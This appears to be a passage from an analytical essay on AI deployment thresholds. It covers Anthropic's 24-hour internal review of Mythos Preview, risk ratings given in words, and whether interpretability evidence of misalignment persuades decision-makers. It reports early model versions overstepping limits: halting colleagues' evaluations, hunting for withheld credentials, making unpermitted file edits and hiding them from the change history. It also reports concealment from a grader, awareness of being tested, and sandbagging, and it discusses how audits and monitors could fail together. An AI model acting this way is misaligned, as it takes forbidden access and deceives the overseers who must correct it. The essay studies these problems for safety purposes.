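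A company still needs a threshold for internal deployment if its staff use an unreleased model for research, because that model is already in service. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos.

### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

With earlier models, Anthropic let its staff start using a new version as soon as evaluations during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company added a 24-hour review before wider staff use. During the review, only a small group could use the model, and nobody could use it in the internal tools that let a model act on its own.

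A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments at once. They ran automated audits of the model's behaviour and repeated them while suppressing its internal representations of being tested. They also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use, which began on February 24, 2026.

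Staff later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one early version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations that other staff were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Others searched the memory of running programs for passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In another case, the model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept the edits out of the change history.

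The review caught none of the most concerning behaviour, and Anthropic gives several reasons for this. Its automated auditor does not imitate very long working sessions well, and much of the behaviour occurred in such sessions. Restricting access to a few people also limited the variety of tasks, and the short deadline encouraged reviewers to look for blatant failures.

The behaviour was also rare. Anthropic reports cover-ups in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, so even a random sample of 10,000 would probably have missed them.

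The review was still worthwhile because it took only a day. If a model is useful for 12 months, a day's delay loses about 0.3% of its value, so even a fairly weak test is worth running. But a day seems too short, because a two-week review would have lost only about 4% of the model's value and given reviewers time to build the long sessions they lacked. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and is preparing more tests that run inside its real tools.

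Monitored internal use did reveal the problems, so it was in effect the second test. Unlike a probe or an audit in a sealed environment, this test could do damage. Anthropic acknowledges that when it first deployed the early versions internally, it did not know how much risk they posed. When deciding whether to run such a test, a developer should count the harm expected during it, which is greatest for the models the developer most needs to investigate.

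### What interpretability contributed

Anthropic used interpretability mainly to understand behaviour it had already seen in Mythos Preview and to check its behavioural tests. It did not set a threshold on any measurement of the model's internals.

When early versions covered their tracks, features linked to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were aware their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear. In at least one training episode, Anthropic found evidence that the model was considering how to hide certain actions from the grader, although none of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

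In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model's internals also suggested that it was privately considering whether it was being tested. Given its other evidence, Anthropic judged this rate low enough for the results to be informative. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so there is no baseline for the 29%. Suppressing the relevant representations made the model somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effect on deception or power-seeking.

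In the risk update, Anthropic gives interpretability a small role in its conclusion. It says the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models is further reassurance that they are not hiding misaligned goals. Most of the argument depends on monitoring during training, behaviour in real use, and tests of how well the model can keep secrets.

### Verdicts in words

To judge the overall risk from Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether the model would attempt something catastrophic and whether the attempt would succeed. For each of the six routes, it listed reasons for thinking the risk was small and rated every reason "weak" or "moderate", never higher. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

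This resembles a pair of tests that a model must fool in turn, so the risk depends on whether both tests could be wrong at once. Anthropic expects its audit to reveal hidden goals and its monitors to catch harmful actions partly for the same reason, which is that the model performs poorly when told to carry out a secret side task. If each safeguard has a 5% chance of failing and they fail independently, both fail 0.25% of the time. But suppose all the failures come from a 10% chance that the model is much better at hiding than the tests suggest, and that each safeguard then fails half the time, independently of the other. Both now fail 2.5% of the time, ten times as often.

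Anthropic's later risk report, from August 2026, expresses the risk as a formula. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the report, the formula adds up the risks from several kinds of misalignment, each calculated by multiplying factors. Most of the factors are rated in words instead of numbers. For severe misalignment that is present in most situations and has gone unnoticed, the probability is "very low", the chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm is "somewhat low", and the size of the harm has no rating. The post identifies the claim that models are bad at acting covertly as the most important in the report, because many of the other claims depend on it.

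Verdicts in words make it hard to tell how the risk is changing. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 as very low but "not fully negligible". In early 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". The summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card first gave the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected in June to "very low" to match the body of the document. By August the rating had risen to "low", and the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 with that rating. The level of risk that would stop a release is therefore somewhere above "low", but outsiders cannot tell how far above.

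The difference matters because one person may read a word as 1% and another may read it as 0.01%. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should reject a model with a 1% chance of being misaligned and deploy one with a 0.01% chance.

There is a reasonable case for describing risk in words rather than as a number. Anthropic says its judgements of what models can do rely increasingly on subjective impressions, because Mythos Preview achieves top scores on many of its objective tests. A single figure based on such evidence would look more precise than it is. But a developer could publish a range, or say what probability would have changed its decision. Outsiders could then work out the cost ratio it was using, and the developer would not have to claim to know the exact risk.

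OpenAI tests how consistently its models follow its Model Spec, the public description of how they should behave. It reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests complement the safety evaluations that inform its release decisions. Average compliance is useful for tracking ordinary behaviour, but two models that both score 87% could differ greatly in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.

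### Would evidence from internals persuade anyone?

Even a good detector helps only if someone acts on its results. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to lead to a costly response such as withdrawing the model.

The essay describes a hypothetical tool, trained to report honestly what a model expects to happen, that predicts an action will have terrible consequences and is probably deliberate. Humans cannot see how the action would cause those consequences, even after an explanation. Redwood thinks the people in charge would not take drastic action on this basis, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. The same would apply to a deception probe whose score rose whenever the model had a fake opportunity to escape. To persuade people, the evidence ultimately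 has to show behaviour that many of them can understand.

Some of the evidence fits this prediction. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the auditors did not act on a probe's high deception scores for one of the sandbaggers, while Anthropic raised its risk rating after models visibly misbehaved.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for evidence from a model's internals. It could lead investigators to inputs on which the model does something plainly bad, though almost any model might look misaligned if they search enough. It could also support one explanation of suspicious behaviour over another. Staff who believe the evidence could watch the model more closely. A company could also promise in advance, perhaps in a binding contract, to act if a detector gives a certain result.

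Redwood is predicting how people will respond, which leaves open how they should respond. At a cost ratio of 100, rejecting a model is justified once the probability of misalignment exceeds about 1%. Evidence can easily raise the probability that far without convincing anyone that the model is misaligned. Managers who wait to be convinced are in effect using a much lower cost ratio.

A developer who waits for behavioural proof is also using a both-flags rule, rejecting a model only if the detector flags it and investigators then find clear misbehaviour. With a threshold of 0.17, the original detector misses 3.4% of misaligned models. Suppose investigators find clear misbehaviour in half of the misaligned models it flags. The developer would then deploy 52% of misaligned models, including those that behave well whenever somebody is watching, which were the main reason for reading models' internals.

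One reader of the essay suggests that interpretability researchers should treat it as a challenge to explain their results better. Better explanations would help, but most flagged models will still be aligned at any strict threshold, so managers will often be right to doubt a particular flag. Committing to a rule in advance seems more promising, because managers then have to accept only that the rule is good on average. They are also more likely to agree to it before they know which model it will stop.

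A developer can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A suspicious reading of the model's internals could automatically trigger a longer audit or a limited release, which are much easier to justify than discarding the model. Companies do sometimes accept substantial costs without behavioural proof, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next model. However, a company may find it easier to postpone a model than to reject one it has already built.
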